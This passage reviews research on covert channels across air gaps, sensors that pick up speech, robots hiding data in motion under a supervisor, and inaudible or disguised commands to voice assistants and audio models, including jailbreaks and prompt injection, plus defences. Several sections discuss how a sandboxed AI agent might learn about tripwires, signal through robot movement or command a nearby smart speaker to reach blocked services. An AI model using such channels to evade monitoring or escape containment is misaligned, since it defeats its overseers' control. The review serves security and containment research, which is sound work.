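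- A radio receiver can detect the switching, but the team tested this only with the antenna touching the USB cable. They recovered one message of six bits and one of 48 bits without errors.

The sender needs administrator rights. At these rates, sending a 256-bit key takes about four to twenty-one minutes, not counting error-checking bits. During that time the computer may show notifications, the phone's screen may light up and the mouse may stop working. Choi and colleagues disclose these limitations, and also state that they have no systematic error rates and that their results may not carry over to other machines.

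They recommend that defenders log repeated on-off commands to the same USB device, restrict software's control over USB power, limit unused ports and keep personal phones away from sensitive computers. A list of permitted devices doesn't help much, because the attack can use an approved mouse. They tested none of these measures, and they note that malware with administrator rights might tamper with the logs.

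The same paper lists heat as the slowest medium. In an earlier experiment called BitWhisper, neighbouring computers exchanged messages through temperature changes at one to eight bits per hour.

The table below gives the rate and distance together where the researchers measured them together.

| Experiment | Physical effect | Rate and distance | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanspach and Goetz, laptop network | Sound from built-in speakers | About 20 bits per second at 19.7 m (near-ultrasound) or 8.2 m (ultrasound) | Malware on every laptop |
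| Guri and colleagues, MOSQUITO | Speakers that work as microphones | 166 bits per second at 3 m; 10 at 4–9 m | Malware on both computers |
| *SmartAttack* | Ultrasound to a smartwatch | Up to 50 bits per second; over 6 m | Malware on the computer and the watch |
| Guri and colleagues, Fansmitter | Fan noise | 0.25 bits per second at 1 m; 0.17 at 4 and 8 m | Malware on the computer and a phone |
| Guri, PIXHELL | Whine of screen components | 5–20 bits per second; about 2 m | Malware on the computer; a microphone nearby |
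| Guri, RAMBO | Radio from memory wiring | 1,000 bits per second | Malware on the computer; a radio receiver |
| *TEMPEST-LoRa* | Radio from a video cable | 21,600 bits per second; up to 81.7 m | Malware on the computer; a radio receiver |
| *TrojPix* | Radio from a video cable | Peak of 8.1 million bits per second; up to 208 m, measured separately | Malware with ordinary rights; a radio receiver |
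| Xiao and colleagues, MagWhisper | Magnetic field of a GPU's power cable | About 133 bits per second at 10 cm | Malware with ordinary rights; a hidden sensor |
| Choi and colleagues, SPECTER | USB power switching | 0.2–1 bit per second; phone plugged in or device in view | Malware with administrator rights |

### What the researchers arranged in advance

All of these senders were already running on the isolated machine when the measurements began. Hanspach and Goetz write that they did not address infection and that the problem exists with any covert channel, and Choi and colleagues put it outside their scope. That is reasonable, but it means every published rate depends on the sender already running there. The 1,000 bits per second in RAMBO applies only after the defence has failed once, and it doesn't help estimate how often the defence fails. The condition is easier to meet for an AI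 agent that can run code, because the operator has deliberately put the agent on the machine.

The receivers also depended heavily on the researchers, who knew when a message was coming, chose where to put the phone or sensor, and could move it if nothing arrived. In the SPECTER radio test, an attacker who could do the same would be close enough to touch the cable. A phone in a visitor's pocket may face the wrong way, or the visitor may leave halfway through the message. Many of the channels are one-way, so the sender cannot confirm that the message arrived. It has to repeat the message to be safe, which takes more time and gives people more chances to notice.

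The common complaint that these experiments take place in quiet rooms is only partly fair. Fansmitter ran its experiments with the air conditioning on, and Hanspach and Goetz used an ordinary corridor and a shared office area without any acoustic preparation. MOSQUITO compared its signal with recordings of music and speech, and found that both have very little energy in the near-ultrasonic range. Noise is a bigger problem for the audible channels, and SPECTER did not study interference with its radio signal.

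Stealth has had less attention than speed. Observers couldn't hear the laptop network, which is some evidence of stealth, but they were participants in an experiment rather than staff at a secure site. For the fans, the screen whine and the USB switching, the main way to avoid detection is to wait until everyone has gone home. That may work in an office, but not if the receiver is a phone that its owner takes home.

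Another reason for caution is that one researcher had a hand in so much of this work. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel wrote or co-wrote the papers on at least five of the experiments described here, including ODINI, and many of the papers they cite. A group that reuses a successful approach may also repeat its choices about what to measure and what to leave out, such as reporting signal strength without error rates.

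Other groups, however, have confirmed the general findings. Hanspach and Goetz sent data across an air gap by sound before MOSQUITO, and Luke Deshotels did the same between smartphones up to 30 metres apart. Researchers at two Chinese universities reproduced ODINI's main claim with MagWhisper, which sent data out of a Faraday cage, and the fastest radio result comes from Shandong. The existence of these channels is well established, but their exact rates and ranges are much less certain because they come from a few machines and, in some cases, from messages shorter than a single word.

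### Whether attackers have used such channels

Guri answers the objection about infection with real cases, which show that a determined attacker can get past an air gap. Stuxnet, a worm that apparently targeted Iran's nuclear facilities, spread through infected USB drives. Another worm, Agent.btz, got into US military networks in a similar way. Guri also cites a 2018 report from the US Department of Homeland Security that Russian hackers had reached isolated systems at electric utilities through their suppliers, and a 2023 report of attacks on industrial organisations in Eastern Europe.

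These cases don't show that anyone has used sound, radio or magnetism to get data out. In the same paper, Guri cites a review by the security company ESET of more than 15 publicly documented toolkits for attacking air-gapped networks, all of which used USB media to move data in and out. SC Media likewise describes the air-gap attacks seen in practice as often relying on USB drives.

An infected USB drive that can get into a site can probably also get out, carrying billions of bits at a time, so an attacker may not need a covert channel. Guri responds that secure sites may ban or strictly control such drives, which would force the attacker to find another way out. But a ban on drives also closes the most common way in. Covert channels seem most useful in a narrower set of cases, where malware arrives by a route that the attacker can't use in reverse. For example, it may be hidden in a supplier's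 software update, or the site may let people bring drives in but destroy them afterwards.

One widely reported but disputed possible exception is BadBIOS, malware that the news site Ars Technica described in October 2013. It supposedly infected a computer's most basic software (the BIOS) and passed messages between isolated laptops by ultrasound. Guri and colleagues wrote in 2016 that researchers "claimed to find" it. Two years later the MOSQUITO paper still called it a claim, although a confirmed case would have made the paper's argument much stronger.

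Hanspach and Goetz published their experiment with a laptop network a month after the BadBIOS story. It shows that laptops can communicate in this way, but it is not evidence that the laptops in the story did. BadBIOS should therefore not count as a real attack unless somebody produces the malware or a recording of its signals.

The papers on Fansmitter, MOSQUITO, PIXHELL and SPECTER cite no other attack in which malware sent data across an air gap by any of these physical effects. Anyone writing such a paper has good reason to look for one, so a confirmed public case probably doesn't exist, or at least didn't when the papers were written. Secret or undetected cases could still exist, because intelligence agencies don't publish their methods, and a site that has never monitored for ultrasound or magnetic signals would have no record of them.

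## Laboratory studies of sensors and motors as channels

A device can still pick up sound after its microphone is removed. MOSQUITO showed that a speaker can work as a microphone. Several sensors that have nothing to do with audio can too.

A sensor responds to a physical change inside itself, so anything that causes that change produces the same reading. A phone's gyroscope contains a tiny vibrating mass, which rotation pushes off its usual path. Sound at the right pitch also pushes it, and the chip then registers a rotation that never happened. An accelerometer registers the forces on a phone, whether they come from a hand or a shaking table. An optical mouse photographs the desk thousands of times a second and calculates its movement by comparing the pictures, so if speech makes the desk vibrate, the mouse records tiny movements.

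Operating systems control access to a sensor based on its intended use. Phone apps need the user's approval to record sound, but they can generally read the motion sensors with few permissions or none. Robots often need motion sensors for balance and navigation, so their designers can't leave them out.

### Sound into a gyroscope

In *GAIROSCOPE*, Guri (2022) sent data from a laptop's speakers to the gyroscopes of nearby phones, using sound too high for most adults to hear. The phones took only 500 gyroscope readings a second, far too few to record such a sound. But the sound makes the readings oscillate, much more slowly than the sound itself, and an app can detect that.

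The tests used three Android phones in a laboratory during working hours, with the ventilation on. In a room four metres by nine, all three phones received the data without errors at one metre. At two metres only one did, and the other two got more than a fifth of the bits wrong. The sound carried further in a room only two metres wide, where the best phone received the data without errors at eight metres, the worst did so only up to two metres, and reception on the third was intermittent. In a separate test with a different encoding, the worst phone received without errors at six metres, and the paper doesn't explain why it did so much better.

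The top rate of 8 bits per second applied only up to one metre. Beyond that, the two main tests ran at 1.4 bits per second. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key takes about three minutes. The paper's comparison table nevertheless lists 8 bits per second and eight metres together.

A phone's gyroscope makes it easier for an attacker to find a receiver, because phones show no warning when an app reads it and some mobile browsers let web pages read it too. Guri argues that an attacker could therefore plant the receiving code on a legitimate website instead of infecting the phone, but the experiments used an installed app. Each phone model also responds only to its own narrow range of pitches. Guri measured these ranges beforehand, but malware on an isolated computer may be unable to identify which phone a visitor is carrying.

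Guri also tested a jammer that drowned out the signal with random ultrasound, but it disturbs the gyroscope too. That may be tolerable for a phone. On a drone, the jammer could do more harm than the leak, because other researchers have used sound to attack drones' navigation through their gyroscopes. For such machines, Guri mentions optical gyroscopes, which sound doesn't affect.

### Vibration through a table

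Computer fans are never perfectly balanced, so they shake the case slightly, and the case shakes the table. In *AiR-ViBeR* (Guri, 2020), a phone's accelerometer picked up changes in the fan speed of a computer on the same table. The receiving app needed no permission from the user.

The rate was half a bit per second, so a 256-bit key would take over eight minutes. With one computer, most positions up to 140 centimetres gave no errors, but the error rate was 8.1% at 110 centimetres and 2.7% at 160. Each test message was 37 bits long, so 2.7% is a single wrong bit in one message. The vibrations also reached an adjoining table. How well they travel depends heavily on the furniture, and Guri didn't attempt a general model. (The comparison table in *GAIROSCOPE* later credits this experiment with 1 bit per second and two metres, both better than the original paper reports.)

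In this experiment, Guri put a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, inside the case and wired it to the fan to send the data, instead of using malware on the computer itself. The test shows that fan vibrations can carry data across a table, but not that software on an unmodified computer can control the fan precisely enough. The method also worked well only with the fan that ventilates the case. Vibrations from the processor's fan reached a phone no more than five centimetres away.

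One defense, a program that changed the fan speed at random, raised the error rate above 30%, though advanced malware could switch it off. An accelerometer attached to the computer could detect unusual vibrations, but someone would have to read its logs.

### Speech from a mouse

Both of these channels need a cooperating sender, but *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that does not. The attack, called Mic-E-Mouse, recovers the speech of unsuspecting people from the movements that a high-end optical mouse reports while it lies still on a desk.

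The raw mouse data sounds like noise, and sixteen volunteers heard no speech in it even after conventional filtering. Fakih and colleagues then trained a neural network on speech recordings paired with the mouse data each one produced. When the volunteers listened to the network's best reconstructions, their word error rate fell to about 17%, though only for a selected set of spoken digits.

With loud speech, at 80 decibels, a speech classifier identified the digits correctly 62% of the time, compared with 99% for the original recordings and 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 54% at 70 decibels and 20% at 60. The paper treats 60 to 80 decibels as the range of normal conversation, so at the quiet end of that range the attack did little better than guessing. Accuracy also varied by surface, from 62% with plastic to 55% with paper and 23% with cardboard.

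Even these figures are optimistic, and Fakih and colleagues call their results an upper bound. The mouse lay on a thin membrane directly above a loudspeaker in a soundproofed box, so the figures don't measure range across a room. The attack also needs a thin desk, a stationary mouse, and a very sensitive sensor, although mice with such sensors already cost less than 50 dollars. Identifying one digit out of ten is also much easier than following a conversation.

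The attack requires little access, since ordinary programs such as games and drawing software can read the mouse without administrator rights. Web pages normally can't carry out the attack because browsers pass on mouse movements too slowly. The suggested defences are a soft mouse pad, which absorbs vibration, and a list of approved mice.

The same paper's comparison table lists 91% accuracy at 55 to 75 decibels for LidarPhone, which used the laser rangefinder of a robot vacuum cleaner, and 26% for the earlier experiment with a phone's gyroscope. The ranking is rough because the studies used different methods and sampling rates, but the most accurate of the three sensors is one that household robots use to navigate.

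These sensors can carry information into an isolated AI system. Even without a microphone, an AI under test might learn about its tripwires if staff discuss them beside the machine. The system would still need access to the raw sensor readings and a way to turn them into words. None of these studies tested whether an AI agent could do this by itself.

### A robot that leaks while it works

A robot can also send data through its motors. Most channels on air-gapped computers used effects that nobody was monitoring, such as radio signals from a video cable. But a robot's operator usually monitors its movements, so hiding a message in them is harder.

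*Let's Talk Through Physics!* (Chan, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) considers malware that has taken over a robot's motors. A supervising computer sends the robot its targets, predicts where it should be (state estimation), and raises an alarm if the sensor readings differ too much from the prediction. The supervisor has to tolerate small errors because motors are imprecise and sensors are noisy. The malware hides its message in deviations of about that size, and an accomplice with a camera reads them.

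The attacker has to trade off leak rate, stealth and control performance. A faster leak leaves less time for each bit, so the robot has to move more sharply or make smaller movements. Larger deviations are easier for the camera to read but also easier for the supervisor to notice, and they may interfere with the task. The attacker can reduce these risks by making the deviations smaller, but then needs a better camera or a slower rate. The deviations also have to cancel out by the time the robot reaches its target, or it will miss.

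The first tests used a small robotic arm with coloured markers. At 5 and 10 bits per second the camera read the message without errors, but at 15 bits per second 15.6% of the bits were wrong. The camera took 30 frames a second, and the researchers found they needed at least three frames per bit, which limited the rate to 10 bits per second. Faster movements also made the arm vibrate more.

The researchers then used a small drone, which leaked data at up to 5 bits per second by turning slightly to the left or right. It followed a circular route about as accurately with the leak as without it. Along one axis, its typical position error was about 3.4 centimetres with the leak and 3.5 without, so a supervisor that checked only the drone's position would not have detected the leak.

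A supervisor that watched the drone's heading and knew the code did much better. The accuracies below are for picking out the leaked data.

| Flight | Leak rate | Method | Supervisor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 1 bit per second | Fixed threshold | 100% |
| Hovering | 2 or 5 bits per second | Fixed threshold | 94% |
| Circling | Not stated | Fixed threshold | 53% |
| Circling | Not stated | Search for peaks in the heading | 91% |

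A fixed threshold worked poorly during the circling flight because the drone's heading drifted anyway. The supervisor did slightly worse at the higher rates, although Chan and colleagues argue that faster leaks are easier to notice. The difference is small and may be due to chance or to the smaller turns the drone made at 5 bits per second.

The trade-off is convincing as an argument, but the paper measures only parts of it. For the arm, it reports the camera's error rate at each speed but doesn't test a supervisor. For the drone, it tests a supervisor but reports no error rates for the accomplice, who watched replays from a motion-capture system rather than footage of the real drone. The supervisor also had an unrealistic advantage, because that system located the drone to within a millimetre. According to the paper, outdoor tracking would probably be much noisier, perhaps too noisy to catch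 a leak, and it suggests checking the integrity of the robot's software instead.

The paper observes that robots increasingly interpret camera images on board, so malware may not need to leak the images themselves. For AI, this matters more than the rates. If a drone's software has already counted the soldiers in view, the number alone is enough. This is Schroeder de Witt's point about the one damaging fact, and it makes a channel of a few bits per second more useful than it looks. The usual remedy of removing the part that leaks, such as a computer's indicator light, is also less practical for a robot because it has to move.

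### Eavesdropping on robots

A robot can leak information without any malware because its motors sound different when it does different things. In *Fingerprinting Robot Movements via Acoustic Side Channel*, Shah and Ahmed (2022) used a smartphone's microphone to identify a robot's individual movements with about 75% accuracy. Accuracy was about 90% for recordings that had gone through internet-call software, which is surprising because such software usually discards some of the sound.

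*WaveVerif* (Erdogan, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of leak for defence. Attackers who have taken over a robot's software can falsify its reports, but a phone on the bench can still record the sound of the arm moving. The system compares that sound with recordings of known movements to check whether the robot did what the operator ordered.

The researchers tested a small desktop arm with the phone 30 centimetres to one metre away. Four kinds of classifier distinguished seven types of movement with an overall accuracy of 80% to 85% in the baseline test, compared with about 14% for guessing. Most scores for simple horizontal movements were above 95%, but some combined movements scored only 50% to 70%. The phone's distance made little difference. Longer jobs, such as packing or picking up and placing objects, gave similar results.

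The method is still rough as a security check. A system that misidentifies 15% to 20% of movements would raise constant false alarms unless it combined evidence over a whole job. Erdogan and colleagues also tested it on movements they had ordered themselves rather than on a robot an attacker had taken over.

Like sound, radio emissions and power use can reveal what a machine is doing. *Reconstructing Robot Operations via Radio-Frequency Side-Channel* (2022) inferred an industrial-type robot's operations from the radio emissions of its motors and electronics, and cites earlier work that recovered the designs of 3D-printed objects from the printer's power use. Encrypting a robot's network traffic doesn't necessarily hide its actions. *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* (2023) identified a robot's actions from the pattern of its encrypted traffic.

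In all of these studies, the eavesdropper learns only what the robot is doing. That information can be sensitive in a hospital or factory, but it leaks by accident and is not a message from the robot. A password stored in the robot's memory doesn't leak unless it affects the robot's movements.

### Whether an AI model has signalled through movement

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured whether an AI model hid messages in the robot movements it chose. Several studies come close, but in each, someone other than the model supplied the message or deliberately built in the signalling.

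The closest study on real hardware is *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel* (Chang, Amir and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Cambridge. Many robot controllers include a little randomness in their actions. The method replaces that randomness with a pattern that depends on a secret key and the message. An observer with the key compares the robot's motion with each possible pattern and picks the best match. In the hardware test, four wheeled robots together sent 8 bits in ten seconds, or 0.8 bits per second. In simulation, three-bit messages took 5.5 to 10.8 seconds, and a six-bit message took 52 seconds in a football game with opponents.

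The purpose is open auditing. For example, a robot could use its movements to identify its operator to anyone who holds the key. Chang, Amir and colleagues hide the message's content but don't claim to hide its existence. More importantly for containment, the software wrapped around the controller inserts the message, and the controller plays no part in composing it. The real robots ran fixed control programs with added noise, and only a simulated two-jointed arm used a trained controller.

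*Cyber-Physical Steganography in Robotic Motion Control* (Chang, Lin and Echizen, 2025) describes experiments that hid messages in the ordinary movements of simulated robots. General-purpose AI models chose the movements as the robots did tasks such as closing a drawer or picking up a can. The sender was a person, who encoded the message by making small changes to the scene that altered the robot's path. The receiver decoded the path from the robot's own monitoring data rather than by watching the robot. The study left out sensor errors and other problems of the physical world.

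The agents in *Steganography in Game Actions* (2024) come closest to being senders themselves. They learned to get through a simulated maze in distinctive ways, so that an observer could tell which agent had made each run, and the agent's identity carried the message. But the researchers had trained them to be distinguishable, and the experiment used no motors or cameras. In *"Robot Steganography"?* (2021), people designed the robot behaviours that carried the messages, and a simple user study confirmed that messages could be hidden in them.

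These studies leave open whether a capable model could signal through a robot's movements if asked. The Cambridge results make this plausible, at least at low rates, but a model that issues commands such as "pick up the cup" may not control movement finely enough. The studies also leave open whether a model would do it unasked, which robotics researchers have barely started to study. *Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 96 papers on robots run by large AI models and found that systematic studies of misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, "remain underexplored".

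## Controlled tests of hidden commands to voice assistants and speech models

Nearly all the covert channels described so far need a receiver running software written to decode the signal. A voice assistant makes an attack much easier because it already listens, turns speech into text and acts on the result. The attacker only has to get the words into its microphone without alerting anyone nearby. Researchers have tried this with ultrasound, laser light and doctored recordings, and measured how often the assistants carried out the commands.

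### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

An ideal microphone produces a voltage proportional to the pressure of the sound. Real microphones and their amplifiers deviate slightly from this, especially when the signal is strong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, describe the deviation with a short formula:

output = A × input + B × input²

- A is the ordinary amplification.
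- B is the strength of the distortion.

The squared term creates frequencies that were not in the original sound. If the input contains two tones, its square contains a tone at the difference between their frequencies, so two ultrasonic tones 1,000 hertz apart produce a 1,000-hertz tone inside the microphone. People in the room can't hear this tone because it exists only in the circuit. A spoken command is a mixture of many tones, and if an attacker shifts the whole mixture into the ultrasonic range, the microphone's distortion shifts it back to the frequencies of speech.

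Devices filter out ultrasound only after the signal has passed through the microphone and amplifier. By then the command is in the normal frequency range of speech, so it passes through the filter.

The team tested 16 kinds of device with seven speech-recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Cortana and Alexa. They played every command through the air from an ultrasonic loudspeaker and counted it as a success only if the device got every word right. Nearly every device obeyed. Silent commands made an iPhone start a video call, put a phone into airplane mode and changed the navigation in an Audi.

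The range varied from 2 to 175 centimetres. An Amazon Echo responded at 165 centimetres, but every phone except the iPhone 4s had to be within 60 centimetres of the loudspeaker. Results varied widely among iPhones running Siri because the effect depends heavily on the microphone hardware.

Background noise also lowered success rates, at least for longer commands. In tests on an Apple Watch, "Hey Siri" worked every time with simulated office or café noise and 90% of the time with street noise. "Turn on airplane mode" worked every time with office noise, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% of the time with street noise.

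Extending the range by adding power is hard. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) point out that loudspeakers also distort strong signals, so a powerful transmitter starts to make the hidden command audible. An earlier team reduced this problem by splitting the signal among 61 speakers, but still reached only 7.6 metres in open space.

### Attacks while the user is talking

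Even when a command is inaudible, an alert user can notice the assistant lighting up or answering a question that nobody asked, and cancel the command. In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (2024), Li, Zeng and colleagues tried to avoid this by attacking while the user was already talking to the assistant, when a response would seem normal.

Playing an ultrasonic command over the user's voice doesn't work. Researchers recorded hidden commands on four phones half a metre away and ran the recordings through a commercial speech-to-text service. The service got about 11% of the characters wrong when the commands played alone, but the error rate rose to as much as 96% when ordinary speech played at the same time.

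The VRIFLE system sends an ultrasonic adversarial perturbation, a signal calculated to make a particular speech recogniser produce the attacker's text whatever the user says. Audible perturbations have to be faint or short so that people don't notice them. Ultrasonic ones can be long and strong, which makes it easier to find one that works on many different sentences.

One VRIFLE signal silenced up to 27,531 utterances not used in designing it, and another replaced 18,956 with the attacker's text. The team tested the attack both on a computer and through the air, and these counts probably come mainly from the computer tests. Through the air, the attack worked from up to 10 metres away. It also worked with portable equipment and everyday loudspeakers.

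The attacker needs to know the inner workings of the speech recogniser and have the same model of recording device. This is hard when the target is a commercial assistant whose maker keeps its software secret, but much easier when the target is a robot that uses a publicly available speech recogniser.

### Jailbreaks in near-ultrasound

The voice assistants of 2017 took short commands, but language models can follow long, detailed instructions, so a hidden channel to one of them has to carry more words with fewer mistakes. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) used such a channel in *Sirens' Whisper* to send jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

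The attack plays sound between 17 and 22 kHz, around the upper limit of hearing, through ordinary loudspeakers. It relies on the same microphone distortion as DolphinAttack, but the team also measured how microphones and rooms alter the signal and corrected for this in advance. The prompts had to be clear when spoken aloud and short enough for voice interfaces, which typically accept less than a minute of speech.

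At most, a commercial model failed to refuse 94% of the prompts, and the highest score for answers that were both specific and convincing was 0.925 out of 1. Typical results were presumably lower. In a controlled study, listeners could not distinguish background sound containing a hidden prompt from the background sound alone. The attacker could prepare the prompts on another model, without access to the target model's internals.

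Ling and colleagues tested the inaudible channel with jailbreaks, but they argue that it could also carry commands to act. A jailbreak is an odd use for such a channel, because anyone who wants a forbidden answer can usually ask for it aloud, and people in the room may hear the reply anyway. The more important result is that the channel carried long, structured text through ordinary hardware.

### Laser light into a microphone

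Microphones also respond to light. Sugawara and colleagues varied the brightness of a laser in step with a recorded voice, and a microphone in the beam produced a matching signal. They concluded that this happens because the light creates a current in the microphone's chip and probably also makes the diaphragm vibrate slightly, as sound would.

The laser tests covered 17 devices, including smart speakers, phones, a camera and a thermostat. A test generally counted as a success only if the device recognised four different commands, each three times in a row. With enough power, the laser could control all 17 at close range.

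A Google Home and an Echo Plus responded to commands from a laser no stronger than a legal pointer at 110 metres, the full length of the corridor. In a more realistic test, the team aimed a laser from a bell tower at a Google Home 75 metres away in another building, and it responded through a closed double-glazed window. For phones and tablets, the range was only 5 to 20 metres, even with a laser 12 times as strong.

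Success dropped sharply beyond 20 metres. A Google Home Mini carried out 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

Light reaches much further than ultrasound, but it needs a clear line of sight to a small opening on the device. Moving the device away from the window or closing an opaque blind stops it. A visible laser also leaves a bright spot. An infrared laser worked too, but for safety the team tested it only at about 30 centimetres.

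### Instructions disguised as echo

AudioHijack, another recent attack, is often grouped with these but works quite differently. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the attack on audio-language models, which take in sound without first turning it into text. An outsider tampers with a recording, and a user then asks a model to do something with it, such as transcribe a meeting or identify a song. The model follows the outsider's instructions instead of the user's.

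The changes AudioHijack makes to a recording are in the audible range, although some press reports called them inaudible. It disguises them as reverberation, the natural echo of a room, so a listener should notice at most slightly more echo.

The outsider can't know what the user will ask, so Chen and colleagues prepared each recording using 100 sample requests and tested it on 100 others. The successful recordings shifted the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input) away from the user's request and towards the recording.

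The average success rate was 79% to 96% on 13 models, according to the abstract. Both ends of that range come from the only three models that can use tools. Attacks on them succeeded 96% of the time at triggering an unwanted web search and 79% of the time at a two-step task, looking up the user's calendar and emailing it to the attacker. For the other kinds of misbehaviour, such as refusing to help, giving false information or passing on a phishing link, the averages ranged from 84% to 94%. One model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to hijack, with success rates of 15% to 42%.

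The researchers also attacked three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral, and told both companies about the flaws. The Microsoft agent carried out unauthorised tool actions in 58% of the tests, and the Mistral agents did so in 65% and 41%. These tests used only recordings that had already worked on a model the team ran itself, so a new recording would probably succeed less often.

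All of these recordings reached the models as files. The paper reports no tests through the air, where the loudspeaker, room and microphone would each alter the echo. As tested, AudioHijack is not a physical side channel. An air gap doesn't protect against it, though, because someone could carry the recording to the isolated machine on a USB drive.

There are several other reasons for caution about the figures:

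- The attacker needs the weights of the target model or a close relative. Many developers publish them, but the makers of many leading commercial models don't.
- The 13 models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest commercial agent had 24 billion. Larger models may respond differently.
- Software, rather than human listeners, judged how noticeable the changes were. It compared each doctored recording with a version of the original that had natural echo added, so the scores don't show whether someone who knew the original would notice a difference.
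- Longer recordings dilute the effect. With 15 seconds of tampering, one attack succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute recording but only 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. Tampering with 30 seconds brought the figure for ten minutes back up to 89%.

### A smart speaker that obeys itself

The simplest of these attacks uses ordinary speech. Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) found in *Alexa versus Alexa* that an Amazon Echo Dot carried out commands played through its own loudspeaker. An attacker who could play audio on the Echo, over Bluetooth or through an internet radio station, could therefore control it without another loudspeaker nearby. The main tests used Bluetooth and synthetic speech.

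An Echo normally lowers its volume once it hears its wake word, so it often failed to understand the rest of a long command. A second flaw kept the volume up. With both flaws, the team

- controlled lights in 14 of 15 attempts
- made phone calls in 11 of 15
- changed a calendar in 8 of 9
- bought something from Amazon in 5 of 5, although once it was the wrong item.

In a study of three households, everyone in the same room heard the test command. Two-thirds of participants heard it through a wall and a closed door, and nobody heard it from further away in the house. The researchers also disguised commands as songs. 83.5% of the samples woke the Echo when another speaker played them, but no song produced a complete command more than 2% of the time when the Echo played it itself.

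The attack matters for AI agents because the Echo did not reliably distinguish a person from a loudspeaker. A sandbox may block a voice agent from the internet, the telephone network and the door locks, but a smart speaker in the same room may have access to all three. If the agent can talk to that speaker, it can use them in any way the speaker's own checks allow. These checks can be weak. Sugawara and colleagues found that Google Home and Alexa speakers refused to make purchases for unfamiliar voices but would unlock doors for them.

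The agent wouldn't need ultrasound or any knowledge of the other device's software. It would only have to say the right words, which even an agent that writes text for a separate speech program could do. None of these studies tested an AI agent in this role. People might well notice an agent giving commands to a smart speaker, but they expect a voice agent to talk, so a spoken command may arouse less suspicion than a fan that keeps changing speed.

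The table below compares how the attacks reached their targets.

| Attack | Delivery in the tests | What the attacker needs | What people might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, DolphinAttack | Ultrasound through the air | An ultrasonic loudspeaker close by | The device's light or reply |
| Li and colleagues, VRIFLE | Ultrasound through the air; also tests on a computer | Details of the speech recogniser; a suitable loudspeaker | A wrong response to a real request |
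| Ling and colleagues, Sirens' Whisper | Near-ultrasound through the air | An ordinary loudspeaker; another model for preparing prompts | The model's reply |
| Sugawara and colleagues, Light Commands | Laser light | A laser and a clear line of sight | A spot of light; the device's light or reply |
| Chen and colleagues, AudioHijack | Audio files | Weights of the target or a close relative; a user who submits the recording | Extra echo; a wrong response |
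| Esposito and colleagues, Alexa versus Alexa | Audible speech from the device's own speaker | A way to play audio on the device | The spoken command |

### Filters and detectors for ultrasound

A filter in the assistant's software comes too late to stop an ultrasonic command, because the microphone has already turned it into normal speech. Zhang and colleagues suggest using microphones that don't respond to ultrasound, or adding a circuit that recognises a hidden command and subtracts it, but they built neither. The iPhone 6 Plus gives some evidence for the first idea, since its assistant activated only from 2 centimetres away and never recognised a full command.

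A filter on the loudspeaker that sends the signal is more promising, but the defender must control that loudspeaker, so it would not stop an attack from a stranger's phone. The 18 kHz filter that Hanspach and Goetz tested on laptops would remove most of the band that Sirens' Whisper uses.

Detectors look for traces that the ultrasound leaves in the recovered speech. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple detector on ten recordings, and it classified all 14 test recordings correctly. But every recording was of a synthetic voice saying "Hey Siri", so the test shows only that a detectable difference exists. A later detector, EarArray, relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound. It detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy and identified the attacker's direction with about 98%, according to the survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023).

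A defence that scores well against DolphinAttack may not work as well against newer attacks. Li and colleagues report that VRIFLE remained effective against six kinds of defence.

The defences against lasers remain untested. Sugawara and colleagues suggest an opaque barrier over the microphone that lets sound travel around it. They also suggest comparing the signals from a device's microphones, because a narrow beam hits only one while a voice reaches them all. This second defence may not work against wider beams, since they also controlled a Google Home from 10 metres away with a beam wide enough to cover the whole device.

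### Checking who is speaking

Speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to an authorised user, did poorly in these tests. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others, 35 of which woke it. Sugawara and colleagues trained four phones and tablets on a woman's voice and found an off-the-shelf synthetic voice that passed on each one. The devices checked only the wake word, so the rest of the command could be in any voice. On smart speakers, voice recognition was off by default and served mainly to personalise answers.

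Those products are several years old, and their makers may have improved them, but synthetic voices have improved too. Esposito and colleagues propose training verification systems on recordings of smart speakers playing commands to themselves, or checking whether a sound comes from a human mouth or a loudspeaker. They also propose that a device ignore any wake word in its own output, but they tested none of these defenses. Ignoring wake words in its own output would stop an Echo from obeying commands it plays itself, but not commands played by another AI agent.

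### Asking for confirmation

A spoken PIN helps only if the device limits guesses. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before requiring the user to open a phone app. A smart lock connected to Google Assistant had no limit, and Sugawara and colleagues opened it with a program that read out one four-digit code after another. Trying every code would take about 36 hours. An attacker can also overhear a spoken PIN.

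Confirmation questions work best when the attacker can't answer them. In the AudioHijack tests, the model Voxtral-Mini often asked the user before sending an email. The calendar theft succeeded 59% of the time on that model, compared with 83% and 95% on the other two. But when the Echo asked for confirmation in the *Alexa versus Alexa* tests, the attacker's recording played a "yes" a few seconds later.

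Sugawara and colleagues suggest asking the user a question with an unpredictable answer, which would be harder to fake, at least for an attacker who can't hear the device. Confirmation on a phone screen would also keep the answer out of the audio channel. Both measures make the assistant less convenient, which is a real drawback for a product people use mainly because they can talk to it.

### Defences inside the model

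Chen and colleagues tested five defences against AudioHijack, most of them adapted from work on text or on older speech recognisers.

| Defence | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Warn the model about tampered audio and show it examples | Success fell by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour |
| Ask the model to check its own answer against the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of clean recordings |
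| Hide parts of the audio and see how much the output changes | Missed 21–36% of attacks when set to give false alarms at the same rate |
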